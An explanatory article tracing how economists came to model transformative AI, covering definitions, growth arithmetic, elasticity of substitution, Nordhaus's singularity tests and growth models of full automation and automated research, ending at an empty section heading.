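# How mainstream economics came to engage with transformative AI

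## What are economists arguing about when they discuss transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, in a much shorter time. Economists who study it ask how it would affect output, wages and the distribution of income and power. For decades, most economists left these questions to science fiction or to the margins of growth theory. Between 2017 and 2026, economists developed formal models and a research agenda, and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American network of academic economists, held a conference and published a volume on the subject. Sixteen Nobel laureates were also among the first signatories of a public statement about it.

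Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, the opening chapter of the NBER volume, describes how AI agents can now assist or replace skilled people in many professional fields. The wider economy has changed much less. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), reports that by September 2026 measured use of AI had grown rapidly while its effects on the labour market remained muted. Economists disagree about how capable AI will become, and at least as much about what very capable AI would mean for growth and paid work.

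### Transformative AI, AGI and full automation

The standard definition of transformative AI comes from outside economics. Karnofsky (2016) defined it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as any AI that sets off a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was about to make risks from AI a major priority. The definition specifies the size of the consequences but not the kind of machine that produces them.

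Because that wording leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a longer version with alternative tests. AI would qualify if it could do, without human help, all the scientific work needed to develop a technology that sets off such a transition. It would also qualify if it could do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016, at roughly the cost of employing people. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons would count too, if they became the main cause of a change on that scale.

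Karnofsky's definition put no limit on how long the change might take. Eight years later, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, credited the definition to him and added that the change must be rapid. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a similar definition from an essay collection that the three edited with two colleagues in 2025. Speed matters because workers, schools and tax systems had decades to adapt to steam and electricity, and a faster change would leave them less time.

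Economists have not yet settled on a definition of transformative AI. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reserve the term for AI that lets capital (machines, buildings, software) replace labour closely enough for capital to drive growth on its own. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines it as machines that perform every economically valuable task better than humans. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), Brynjolfsson and his co-authors moved to a numerical test, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports as productivity growth of at least three to five times the historical average. An AI that tripled productivity growth but left most people in work would meet that test but not the definition in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Economists who disagree about whether transformative AI is near may therefore have different events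 in mind.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can do, whatever its effect on the economy. Some economic models use the term more broadly. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) use it to mean AI that can perform all tasks humans can perform. AI could also be transformative well short of AGI. Karnofsky's example is a system that lacks many human abilities but speeds up research as much as the Scientific Revolution did, by reading the scientific literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments.

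Full automation means that machines can do every task that people now do for pay. This includes physical work, so it requires capable robots as well as software that can do tasks like drafting contracts. Korinek and Suh point out that a society might still reserve some of the work of priests, judges and lawmakers for people, even when machines could do it. Human economic irrelevance goes further and means that human work makes no material difference to total output. People might still work in such a world, for example because they enjoy it, but output would be about the same without their work.

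### The arithmetic of growth

Income per person in the technologically leading countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021). World output has grown faster, by about 3% a year, because population has risen and poorer countries have caught up. Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in world output of at least 30% a year, and most later definitions are the same.

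Growth compounds, so the gap between these rates is far larger than it looks. An economy growing at 2% a year takes about 35 years to double, compared with about 2.6 years at 30%.

| Growth per year | What the rate corresponds to | Time to double | Size after 25 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Income per person in leading countries since 1900 | 35 years | 1.6 |
| 3% | World output since 1900 | 23 years | 2.1 |
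| 15% | US growth in 2030 in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues | 5 years | 33 |
| 30% | Threshold for explosive growth | 2.6 years | about 700 |

Davidson's shorter account, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), illustrates the threshold with the history of electrification. Britain and the United States took 70 years, from 1880 to 1950, to electrify their factories and homes, and at ten times the pace they would have needed seven.

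Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, tighten the definition to exclude rebounds by requiring output to exceed its highest level in any earlier year by 30%. If a war halved world output and output then grew 40% the next year, it would still be at only 70% of its old peak.

In a model, a growth singularity is growth that keeps accelerating without limit, in some cases so fast that output reaches infinity at a finite date. An economy that grew by 30% every year forever would have explosive growth but no singularity, because its growth rate would be constant. Since no real economy can produce an infinite amount, some authors use "singularity" for a practical threshold, such as growth of 20% a year.

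### How economists describe machines and work

Most of the models in this debate are task-based, meaning they treat production as many tasks, each done by people or by machines. Korinek and Suh use an example from their own profession. "Teaching economics" is a single entry in the American database of occupations, but it includes recalling theories, preparing slides, answering students' questions, grading problem sets and many other tasks. A machine might take over only the grading. Korinek and colleagues divide work further, counting each performance of a task separately, such as the review of one contract. In their model, the firm gives each review to a lawyer or a machine, whichever is cheaper. If the lawyer charges $300, even a very capable machine won't get the work at $400, but it will at $30.

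How automation affects total output then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or good can replace another. Two brands of petrol are almost perfect substitutes, while a left shoe can hardly replace a right one. When the elasticity is below one, the scarce input limits total output. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5, though they note that published estimates range from below one to above it.

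A small calculation shows how much hangs on this number. Suppose machines do half of all tasks and people do the other half, with equal weights. Call the amounts of work M and H, and let both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, the standard formula is

output = 1 / (0.5/M + 0.5/H).

If machines do ten times as much of their half, output rises by only about 80%. Even if they do a million times as much, output stays just below a ceiling of double its starting level. Displaced workers could move to the human half and double H, which would raise the ceiling to four times the starting level. With an elasticity of one or more, output would have no ceiling. Economists call the human half a bottleneck, or weak link, meaning a task or input that nobody can expand quickly and that limits the output of everything that depends on it.

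Whether an input stays scarce depends on whether it is reproducible, meaning that investment can produce more of it. Machines and computing power are reproducible, but land is not. In Davidson's example, giving a billion new laptops to the workers who need them most would raise world output, but after ten billion, another billion would add very little because nobody would be left to use them. If a firm could also build AI systems that did anything a person can do with a laptop, the number of people would no longer limit how much extra laptops add to output.

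Korinek (2024), in a research summary also called *The Economics of Transformative AI*, reads economic history the same way. Before industrialisation, land was the scarce input, and population grew to whatever the land could feed. Industry then made machines plentiful, labour became the scarce input, and wages rose. Transformative AI could make human-level intelligence reproducible as well, leaving land, raw materials and perhaps energy as the scarce inputs.

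Total factor productivity is output relative to all measured inputs combined. A bakery that buys a second oven and bakes more bread has added capital. If better scheduling gets 10% more loaves out of the same staff, flour and ovens, its total factor productivity has risen by 10%. *AI and the Economy* (2026) explains that AI can raise output either as another kind of capital that firms accumulate or by improving the use of everything they already have.

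The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. In a country with an income of $100 billion where workers earn $60 billion, it is 60%. Workers' total pay can rise even as the share falls. If that country's income doubled while the share fell to 45%, workers would earn $90 billion. Trammell and Korinek note that a roughly constant growth rate and labour share have been cornerstones of growth theory since Nicholas Kaldor identified them in 1957. In almost all the models they review, neither would stay constant if production were fully automated.

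### Why capability, growth and employment can come apart

AI could become very capable without causing fast economic growth. The economist Ben Jones, whose chapter Agrawal and colleagues summarise in their introduction, argues that even unlimited machine intelligence would be slowed by physical experiments, regulation and the time people take to adopt its inventions. An AI might design a drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trial would still take years. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues more generally that as long as production needs some human thinking, AI raises output but the scarcity of human thinking holds growth back, even when machines have fully taken over some of the essential tasks. Growth is likely to accelerate only once human thinking is no longer essential.

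Growth may also be fast while people still work. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, which would be a social disaster by present standards. Yet most people still have jobs, and the labour share is 45%. The growth rate is half the threshold for explosive growth, and the model leaves out rapid advances in robotics.

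Trammell and Korinek describe a purer case, in which machines can build more machines without human help but consumer goods still require human labour. Consumption can then grow rapidly while the labour share stays constant, but only if the elasticity of substitution in consumer goods is exactly one. They set the case aside for that reason. It shows that this outcome is logically possible, but it is a poor guide to what is likely.

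### Studying a scenario, thinking it possible, expecting it

Mainstream economics here means work from leading journals, the NBER, central banks and prominent university departments. Much of the early writing on explosive growth falls outside it. Karnofsky and Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy, and Erdil and Besiroglu published through Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Trammell and Korinek's review also started outside the mainstream, but it became an NBER working paper in 2023 and appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026.

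Publishing a paper about a scenario is weak evidence that an economist believes it will happen, because economists can study scenarios they don't think likely. The organisers of the NBER conference asked their authors to suspend disbelief and assume that transformative AI exists. Trammell and Korinek give no probabilities for the outcomes they model, and neither do Korinek and colleagues for their three scenarios.

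Thinking a scenario possible means giving it a probability too large to ignore. The NBER volume's editors write of a "non-zero probability scenario", which could mean one chance in a thousand or six in ten. The laureates who signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) likewise warned about what AI could do. Davidson is more specific, giving explosive growth this century a probability of at least 10%.

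Most economists do not expect widespread automation and explosive growth, in the sense of thinking them more likely than not. Erdil and Besiroglu come close, giving this scenario roughly even odds by 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030. They thought such progress could bring major increases in growth, but they still predicted overall that American output and productivity would stay close to historical trends.

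Their view of what rapid progress would bring is a conditional forecast, which assumes that a stated AI scenario comes about. Their overall prediction is an all-things-considered forecast, which also allows for the chance that the scenario never arrives. The two can differ widely. Davidson, for example, gives explosive growth a chance of more than one in three if human-level AI is developed in time, and he gives that condition a chance of more than 30%. Multiplying the two gives his 10% forecast for the century, so quoting the one in three as that forecast would overstate it about threefold.

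## Why did economists long set explosive growth and full automation aside?

Machines had been taking over human work since the eighteenth century without leaving workers permanently poor or idle, and growth rates in the leading economies had stayed roughly constant for more than a century. Most economists saw little reason to expect either pattern to break. A few considered machines that could do everything, but this research had little influence on how the profession modelled growth.

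### Rising wages and the lump of labour

In the 1810s, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed the machines that threatened their trade. They had some reason to, since handloom weavers lost their livelihoods over the following decades and British wages were slow to rise. But from about mid-century, wages grew along with output. In the United States, farming employed about 40% of workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, yet the decline did not leave a large group of farmworkers permanently unemployed.

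This history led economists to warn against the lump-of-labour fallacy, a name that goes back to the British economist David Schloss in 1891. The fallacy is the assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does is lost to people. Suppose a new machine halves the price of shirts. Some shirtmakers lose their jobs, but a customer who used to spend £40 on shirts can now buy twice as many, or buy the same number and spend the other £20 on something else. Either way, someone has to supply what the customer buys with the savings.

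The argument is right about the amount of work, but it doesn't establish whether people or machines will do it. If machines can also supply whatever the customer buys with the spare £20 for less than a person would charge, the extra spending creates no extra jobs. Economists could safely ignore this gap while each machine did only a narrow range of tasks.

### Models built for steady growth

Growth theorists treated the steady growth of the leading economies as the main fact their models had to reproduce. In Robert Solow's 1956 model, each additional machine adds less to output than the one before, so saving and investment cannot keep income per person growing on their own. Sustained growth comes from technical progress, whose constant rate is set outside the model. Later modellers usually looked for a "balanced growth path", on which output grows at a constant rate for ever, and they regarded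 accelerating growth as a defect in a model.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, noted that the standard models still assumed steady growth. Explosive growth had turned up only occasionally, he wrote, "as a curiosity". It came from models of the kind that Paul Romer developed in 1986 and 1990, in which the economy produces knowledge much as it produces goods. In Nordhaus's simplified version,

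new knowledge each year = (λY)^β,

where Y is output and λ is the fraction of it that goes to research. If β is greater than one, doubling research spending more than doubles the flow of new knowledge. The knowledge raises output, the higher output pays for more research, and the growth rate climbs without limit.

Few economists took this seriously as a description of the world. Diminishing returns to research seemed more likely, and productivity growth had not accelerated. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones pointed out that the number of American scientists and engineers in research had risen about fivefold since 1950 with no rise in the growth rate.

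Forecasts from outside economics didn't make explosive growth seem more plausible. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* appeared in 2005, was the best-known advocate of the idea that computing would transform everything. According to *kurzweilomics revisited*, his reasoning implied that the American economy should have grown by at least 3.5% a year from about 2002. Up to 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004 and in 2021, when the economy was rebounding from the pandemic.

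### Keynes, Simon, Leontief and Hanson

In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), John Maynard Keynes imagined that in a hundred years people would be eight times better off and work perhaps 15 hours a week. He thought their real problem would be how to fill their leisure. Growing eightfold in a century takes only 2.1% a year, so although Keynes is often remembered as a prophet of technological upheaval, he expected ordinary growth to eventually give people enough. Economists have generally credited his forecast of income but faulted his forecast of working hours. With the hundred years nearly over, Nordhaus saw no sign that people had become satiated with goods or had too much leisure.

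Herbert Simon was a founder of AI research and a leading economist. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he predicted that within about twenty years computers would be able to do anything a man can do. Yet he expected productivity to keep rising without accelerating much, and workers to receive almost all of the gain.

Simon started with the cost of making one unit of a good. Say the good sells for a dollar, of which 70 cents pays for labour and 30 cents for capital. If automation cuts the labour needed by a fifth, the cost falls to 86 cents. Competing firms then rush to expand, bidding up wages or the return on capital until the cost is back at a dollar. Simon thought savers would supply as much capital as firms wanted at roughly the going return. In that case the whole increase goes to wages, which rise by 25%.

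Nordhaus called this analysis pathbreaking but thought Simon was wrong to assume that capital's share of income would stay roughly constant. In the example, if machines need no labour at all, a higher wage cannot bring the cost back up to a dollar, so the return on capital must rise instead. Owners can then reinvest those returns in more machines. Nordhaus concluded that if computers could do everything people do, as Simon accepted, productivity would probably accelerate a great deal, a consequence Simon had missed.

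In 1983 Wassily Leontief, who had won the Nobel Prize in 1973, argued that human labour would lose its place as the most important factor of production, just as horses had lost theirs on the farm when tractors arrived. Lower "wages" could not have saved the horses once a tractor could plough a field for less than the cost of a horse's feed. Economists mostly grouped Leontief with Keynes, as another distinguished economist whose predicted unemployment had not arrived. They also replied that people, unlike horses, can learn new trades, own capital and vote. Capital and votes may well protect people's incomes, but they don't keep people's labour useful.

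Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, came closest to the models of the 2020s. In "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence", a 2001 manuscript, he added machines that could do human jobs to a standard growth model. In his model, computers at first take only the jobs at which they have the greatest advantage, which makes the remaining human work more valuable and raises wages. Later, when computers can do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as the price of computers, while the economy's growth rate rises tenfold or more. The profession hardly responded, and sixteen years later Nordhaus (2017) listed the paper as an unpublished manuscript.

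### Nordhaus's model of a singularity

William Nordhaus was an unusual author for this subject because he was a Yale professor who had spent decades on growth and climate economics, work that later won him the 2018 Nobel Prize. In an NBER working paper from September 2015, he warned readers trained in economics that his section on AI was "likely to read like science fiction". In the journal version, Nordhaus (2021), the phrase became "economic science fiction", but the paper was now in one of the American Economic Association's own journals.

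Nordhaus estimated that the cost of a standard computation had fallen by about 53% a year since 1940, yet the wider economy had not accelerated. He thought this was because people need food as well as information, and firms also need labour, energy and materials. The effect of cheaper information therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution between information and other goods and inputs.

He looked first at what people buy. In a simple case, an economy produces only information, whose productivity grows by 10% a year, and handicrafts, whose productivity doesn't grow. If the elasticity is below one, people spend a growing share of their income on handicrafts as information gets cheaper, and overall growth falls towards zero. If it is above one, spending moves towards information and growth rises towards 10%. Growth can't exceed 10%, so consumer demand alone cannot produce unlimited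 acceleration. The shift is also slow. With an elasticity of 1.25, computers' share of consumer spending would have risen from 2.0% in 2000 to 2.6% ten years later. This is close to what happened, and it would have added only 0.06 percentage points to annual growth.

A true singularity can arise in production. In Nordhaus's model, firms combine labour with "information capital", such as computers and software. The productivity of this capital rises at a constant rate h, and people invest a fixed fraction of output in more of it. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is below one, scarce labour limits production and growth in output per person falls towards zero. If the elasticity is exactly one, growth settles at a constant rate, which would be 5% a year per person if h were 10% and capital earned a third of all income.

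When the elasticity is above one, labour matters less and less, and output ends up roughly proportional to the quantity of information capital, K, times its productivity: Y = cAK, where c is a constant. The growth rate is then

growth of output = h + s × c × A.

The growth rate rises every year because A does. Information capital produces output, part of the output becomes more information capital, and each new unit is better than the last. Output in this model stays finite at every date, but its growth rate rises without limit.

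Nordhaus doubted the result, so he checked it with a simulation. He held the workforce constant, set h at 10% and the elasticity at 1.25, and found that growth "goes off the charts after about 70 years". Workers' share of income falls towards zero, but their wages are growing by 200% a year in year 80. Nordhaus had described the singularity as the point at which humans become economically irrelevant, and his model comes close to that point with everyone still employed and extremely well paid.

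### The seven tests

Nordhaus then asked whether the American economy showed any sign of heading this way. He defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year and derived seven signs that it was approaching. The table gives the 2015 paper's results.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the US data showed | Result | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a rising share on the goods that get cheaper fastest | The share of such goods drifted slightly down | Negative | – |
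| Productivity growth accelerates | Total factor productivity grew by 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, with a slight downward trend | Negative | – |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive | About 100 years |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster relative to wages | Annual fall of 1.4% in 1960–1990, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative | – |
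| The capital stock grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio of capital to output fell slowly | Negative | – |
| Information capital becomes most of the capital stock | Software and research rose from 1.5% to 5.2% of private capital in 1960–2012 | Positive | More than 100 years |
| Wage growth accelerates | Real pay grew by 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in 1990–2000 and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative | – |

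The two dates come from extending past trends. In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income passes 80%. Nordhaus calculated that if the share kept rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, the United States would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years. That was about 85 years away in 2015, which his summary table rounds up to 100.

Nordhaus also considered the complaint, common in Silicon Valley, that official statistics miss most of the value of digital goods. Businesses buy about three quarters of information technology, and any benefit to them should appear in the measured productivity of airlines, shops and other users. Consumers' purchases came to about 2.5% of GDP. He supposed that the statistics understated productivity growth in these products by 10 points a year, and put the resulting error for the whole economy at 0.025 points, though the arithmetic gives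 0.25. An error of 0.25 points would be noticeable next to productivity growth of 1.3%, but it is far too small to hide a singularity.

In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus dropped the tests on wages and the price of capital goods, made mismeasurement a separate test (which came out negative), and added a direct test of whether the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital exceeds one. The whole model depends on this elasticity, but the evidence put it near one, so he marked the test ambiguous. Of six tests on the production side, three were now negative, one was ambiguous and two were weakly positive. He still concluded that the singularity "is not near".

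Hanson welcomed the paper in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He pointed out that other economic models of a singularity were possible but said this one set a good standard, and he asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fitted the data better. Growth theorists took up that task from 2017.

### What trend tests can detect

Nordhaus designed the tests so that others could update the results over time. They work best for a slow transition. In his model the elasticity never changes and capital's share rises for decades before growth takes off, so he could reassure readers that there would be plenty of warning before capital displaced labour.

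A sudden break from past trends might come with very little warning. In 1900 the United States had more than 21 million horses and mules, and the number had been rising for decades, partly because railways created freight to haul to and from the stations. An economist who extended that trend would have predicted further growth, but by 1960 about three million were left.

Nordhaus recognised that full automation differs in kind from earlier automation. In the 2017 revision, he wrote that cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none raises it infinitely. His tests would show the first cut as a modest productivity gain, without indicating that the second was coming.

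In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital and labour can be poor substitutes at any given moment because tasks depend on one another. But as machines accumulate data and capital, they can become productive enough to make substitution easy in the long run. A low elasticity of substitution in past data would then be no guide to the future. Official figures are also slow to reveal a change. *Equations of Motion for an Economy* (2026) estimates that within about 13 years of AI coming into large-scale use, or one lifetime of capital equipment, annual US data could settle whether AI has broken the post-war growth pattern.

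The negative results are some evidence that ordinary computers and software were not moving the economy towards a singularity. If they had been, signs of it should have appeared in wages, prices or productivity by 2014, after half a century of their use. But the tests are weak evidence about AI that can do most cognitive work, because no such AI existed in the years they cover.

### Two of the tests in 2026

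Productivity still shows no clear acceleration. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in American nonfarm business rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. But quarterly figures are volatile, and the rise over the full year was 2.1%, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In March the Bureau put average growth over the current business cycle, which began at the end of 2019, at 2.2% a year. This is faster than in the 2010s but close to the average since 1947. Nordhaus used total factor productivity, which usually grows more slowly than output per hour. By either measure, growth is far below what his model would produce on the way to a singularity.

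Labour's share of income has moved much more. It fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Second Quarter 2026, Revised*. Another measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, was 49.6% in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

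On the Bureau's measure, capital's share of income, counted as everything that doesn't go to labour, is now 47.2%. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts labour's share in early 2000 at 63.9%, so capital has gained about 0.42 points a year since then. That rate is approximate because the Bureau revises the series. It is slightly below the pace Nordhaus projected and would take capital's share past 80% in about 2104, so labour's record low barely changes his projected date.

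The projected date for the 80% mark depends heavily on the period chosen. Labour's share was mostly between 54% and 57% from 2010 on, then fell by 0.9 points in a single quarter of 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). If it kept falling at that rate, the 80% mark would move forward to about 2035. One quarter is far too little data for a forecast, but a real break in the trend would also begin with a few unusual quarters.

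It is also unclear whether AI caused the fall in labour's share of US income. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a speech that the decline began in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Firms began to use generative AI two decades later. In 2015, Nordhaus cautioned that economists did not understand why capital's share was rising, and that the measure includes depreciation, mineral royalties and some income that belongs to labour.

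## What did growth theorists find when they modelled full automation?

Two years after Nordhaus first ran his tests, economists met in Toronto for the NBER's first conference on the economics of AI. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto organised it and edited the resulting 2019 volume, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*. Most of the discussion was about AI as it then existed, but one paper worked out what would happen to growth if machines could do everything.

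### The Toronto conference

NBER's programme, *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists fourteen papers presented over two days in September, on subjects including privacy, trade, market design and competition. Three leading AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, spoke at dinner. Only a few papers dealt with machines that replace workers on a large scale, including one by Joseph Stiglitz and Anton Korinek on income distribution. Agrawal and colleagues later described the 2019 volume as mainly about narrow AI, systems that excel at specific tasks.

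Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics, went much further. He was there to discuss a paper on behavioural economics, but had heard people ask whether anything would be reserved for humans. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, Kahneman (2019) replied that he saw no reason to set limits on what AI can do. He said that the brain is "made of meat, but it's a computer", and that deep learning had taken off only eight years earlier.

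Other speakers had suggested that judgment would stay human. Kahneman thought people were poor at it, because the same person often gives different answers when shown the same case twice. In the studies he cited, psychologists had clinicians make many predictions, then fitted a simple equation to each clinician's answers. The equation predicted outcomes better than the clinician it imitated, because it left out the random variation. LeCun had said that people would always prefer emotional contact with other people. Kahneman thought this was probably wrong, and imagined many old people preferring a friendly robot's care to their children's.

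He concluded that computers would eventually do nearly everything people can do, but he gave no date and didn't discuss how such machines would affect the economy. These were spoken remarks, and he admitted that he hadn't understood most of the previous day's talks.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, presented later the same morning, examined the conditions under which AI could cause a massive rise in growth or even a singularity, and whether those conditions were plausible. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, all established growth theorists, wrote the paper. Aghion later shared the 2025 Nobel Prize.

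### Fading, steady and accelerating growth

In growth models, the effect of full automation depends on how much output rises when an economy doubles the inputs it can accumulate. If an economy invests a fixed fraction of its output in machines that never wear out, and output is proportional to K^a, where K is the stock of machines, then the stock grows at a rate proportional to K^(a−1). Each economy in the table starts at 5% growth a year.

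| Returns to machines | Value of a | Growth of the machine stock at the start | After the stock has grown tenfold | After it has grown a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | 1/3 | 5% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Constant | 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Increasing | 1.2 | 5% | 7.9% | 12.6% |

With diminishing returns, growth fades, as in Solow's model. A firm that keeps buying machines runs short of people to work with them.

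An economy with constant returns to machines grows at a steady rate. Returns are constant if the machines need no workers, because twice as many machines can then produce twice as much, including twice as many new machines.

With increasing returns, growth accelerates. In the table's example, the stock would reach infinity after 100 years. The usual source of increasing returns is knowledge, because everyone can use the same idea at once. A country that doubles its factories can double its output with the designs it already has. If it also improves the designs, output more than doubles.

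### Almost full automation

Aghion and colleagues started from a model that Joseph Zeira published in 1998, in which machines take over tasks one at a time and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. Growth in income per person is then

growth = g / (1 − α),

where g is the rate of technical progress and α is the share of production that machines have taken over. Automation raises growth because better technology raises output, and part of that output becomes more machines. If g is 1.33%, income per person grows by 2% a year when α is one third, by 4% when α is two thirds and by about 13% when α is 90%.

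The twentieth century doesn't fit this model. Automation advanced throughout the century, so growth and capital's share of income should both have risen, but they were roughly stable for most of that time. Aghion and colleagues therefore lowered the elasticity below one, so that the tasks people still do limit total output.

In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The share of tasks that machines do approaches 100%, yet growth settles at 2% a year and workers still earn about two thirds of all income. Trammell and Korinek explain why in their revised survey. Suppose 1,000 workers do 100 tasks, with ten workers on each. Once machines have taken half of the tasks, each remaining task has 20 workers, and once they have taken half of the rest, each has 40. Steady automation thus steadily increases how much of each remaining human task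 gets done, and because those tasks are the scarce ones, this produces steady growth.

So even an economy in which machines do 99% of tasks might grow no faster than the United States has since 1900. This holds only if automation isn't too fast compared with investment. Otherwise, machines become the scarce input, and the economy behaves as if it were already fully automated. The simulation also leaves out improvements in the machines themselves, which would generally make growth unsteady.

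### Machines that make machines

When machines can do every task, output no longer depends on the number of workers. In the simplest model it is proportional to capital:

Y = AK, and growth = sA − d.

A is the amount one unit of capital produces each year, s is the fraction of output that people save and invest, and d is the fraction of capital that wears out each year.

Suppose an economy invests 25% of its output (s), 5% of its machines wear out each year (d), and each dollar of machines produces a third of a dollar of output a year (A). Machines worth $100 then produce about $33 of output a year, of which $8.33 goes into new machines. Replacing worn-out machines takes $5, so the stock grows by $3.33, or about 3.3%. If A doubles to two thirds, investment rises to $16.67 while replacement still takes $5, so growth more than triples to about 11.7%.

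Full automation alone therefore doesn't guarantee explosive growth. In the example with A at one third, an economy without human labour grows about as fast as the world economy has since 1900. To reach 30% a year with the same saving and depreciation, A would have to be 1.4, which means machines producing 1.4 times their own value every year. A robot that can do any job would fall far short of that if it were very expensive to build.

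Technical progress changes the result, because it raises A. As in Nordhaus's model, the growth rate then climbs without limit:

growth = g + sA − d,

where g is now the rate at which A rises. If A starts at one third and rises by 2% a year, growth is 5.3% at first, 13.7% after 35 years and just over 30% after 70. Aghion and colleagues call this kind of singularity, in which output stays finite at every date, a Type I growth explosion.

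Growth also depends on the saving rate. If people saved only 15% of income, the economy with A at one third would not grow. Saving might fall as people get very rich, or rise because investment pays so well. Trammell and Korinek show that, under the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating as long as A keeps rising. Growth would level off only if people became ever less willing to postpone consumption as they grew richer.

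Full automation may be harder to reach than to sustain. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that workers' savings fund some of the investment in automation. If automation cuts labour income quickly, it can reduce its own funding. In their model, automation finances itself only when savings from the income of machines and artificial labour cover all the investment it needs. An economy could therefore have the technology for full automation before it has the savings to pay for it.

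### Machines that do the research

So far technical progress has arrived at a constant rate from outside the model. Aghion and colleagues also let machines produce it. In their model,

new ideas each year = research effort × A^φ,

where A is now the stock of ideas. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If it is positive, a larger stock of ideas makes further discoveries easier. If it is negative, the easy discoveries are gone and each new one takes more effort.

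While some research tasks still need people, the number of researchers limits research effort. Gradual automation then raises growth without making it explode. Once machines do all the research, effort depends only on the stock of capital:

new ideas each year = K × A^φ.

People still make all the goods in this version of the model, but there is now a feedback loop in which better ideas raise output, some of the output becomes machines, and the machines produce more ideas. If φ is greater than zero, output reaches infinity at a finite date, which Aghion and colleagues call a Type II explosion.

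A simplified version, in which capital grows in step with ideas, shows how abruptly this happens. Suppose φ is one half and technology is improving by 2% a year when machines take over research. The rate of improvement takes 50 years to double to 4%, another 25 to reach 8%, and then 12.5 to reach 16%. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the rate becomes infinite in year 100, even though the economy would look rather ordinary for most of that century.

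The outcome therefore depends on φ, and Aghion and colleagues note that most evidence favours low values. Part of the reason is the "burden of knowledge", meaning that human researchers must learn more and more to reach the frontier of their field. An AI that can absorb a much larger share of existing knowledge might escape that burden. But new ideas may also be getting scarcer, and Aghion and colleagues point out that replacing human researchers with AI would not change which ideas are left to find.

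Trammell and Korinek collect estimates of the ratio of how strongly extra research effort speeds up progress to how strongly past progress slows it down. With a constant population, automating only research causes an explosion only if this ratio is above one.

The best-known estimate of the ratio, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in 2020, is about one third. At that value, research effort has to rise eightfold each time technology doubles to keep progress at the same pace. But doubling technology lets the economy build only about twice as many machines, so the feedback weakens and growth fades. Another estimate allows for a decline in researchers' average ability as the profession expanded and puts the ratio at three fifths, which is still too low to keep growth from fading.

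In computing, by contrast, the estimated ratio is about five for semiconductors, assuming the industry owed nothing to discoveries made elsewhere, and it also appears to be above one for AI software. Growth might therefore explode in an economy whose progress depended only on better chips and software. It is much less certain that the rest of the economy would follow, since improvements may also require information that comes only from using technology in practice.

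Even with a low ratio, automated research could bring a long period of rapid progress. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips had been doubling about every ten months.

### Explosions without full automation

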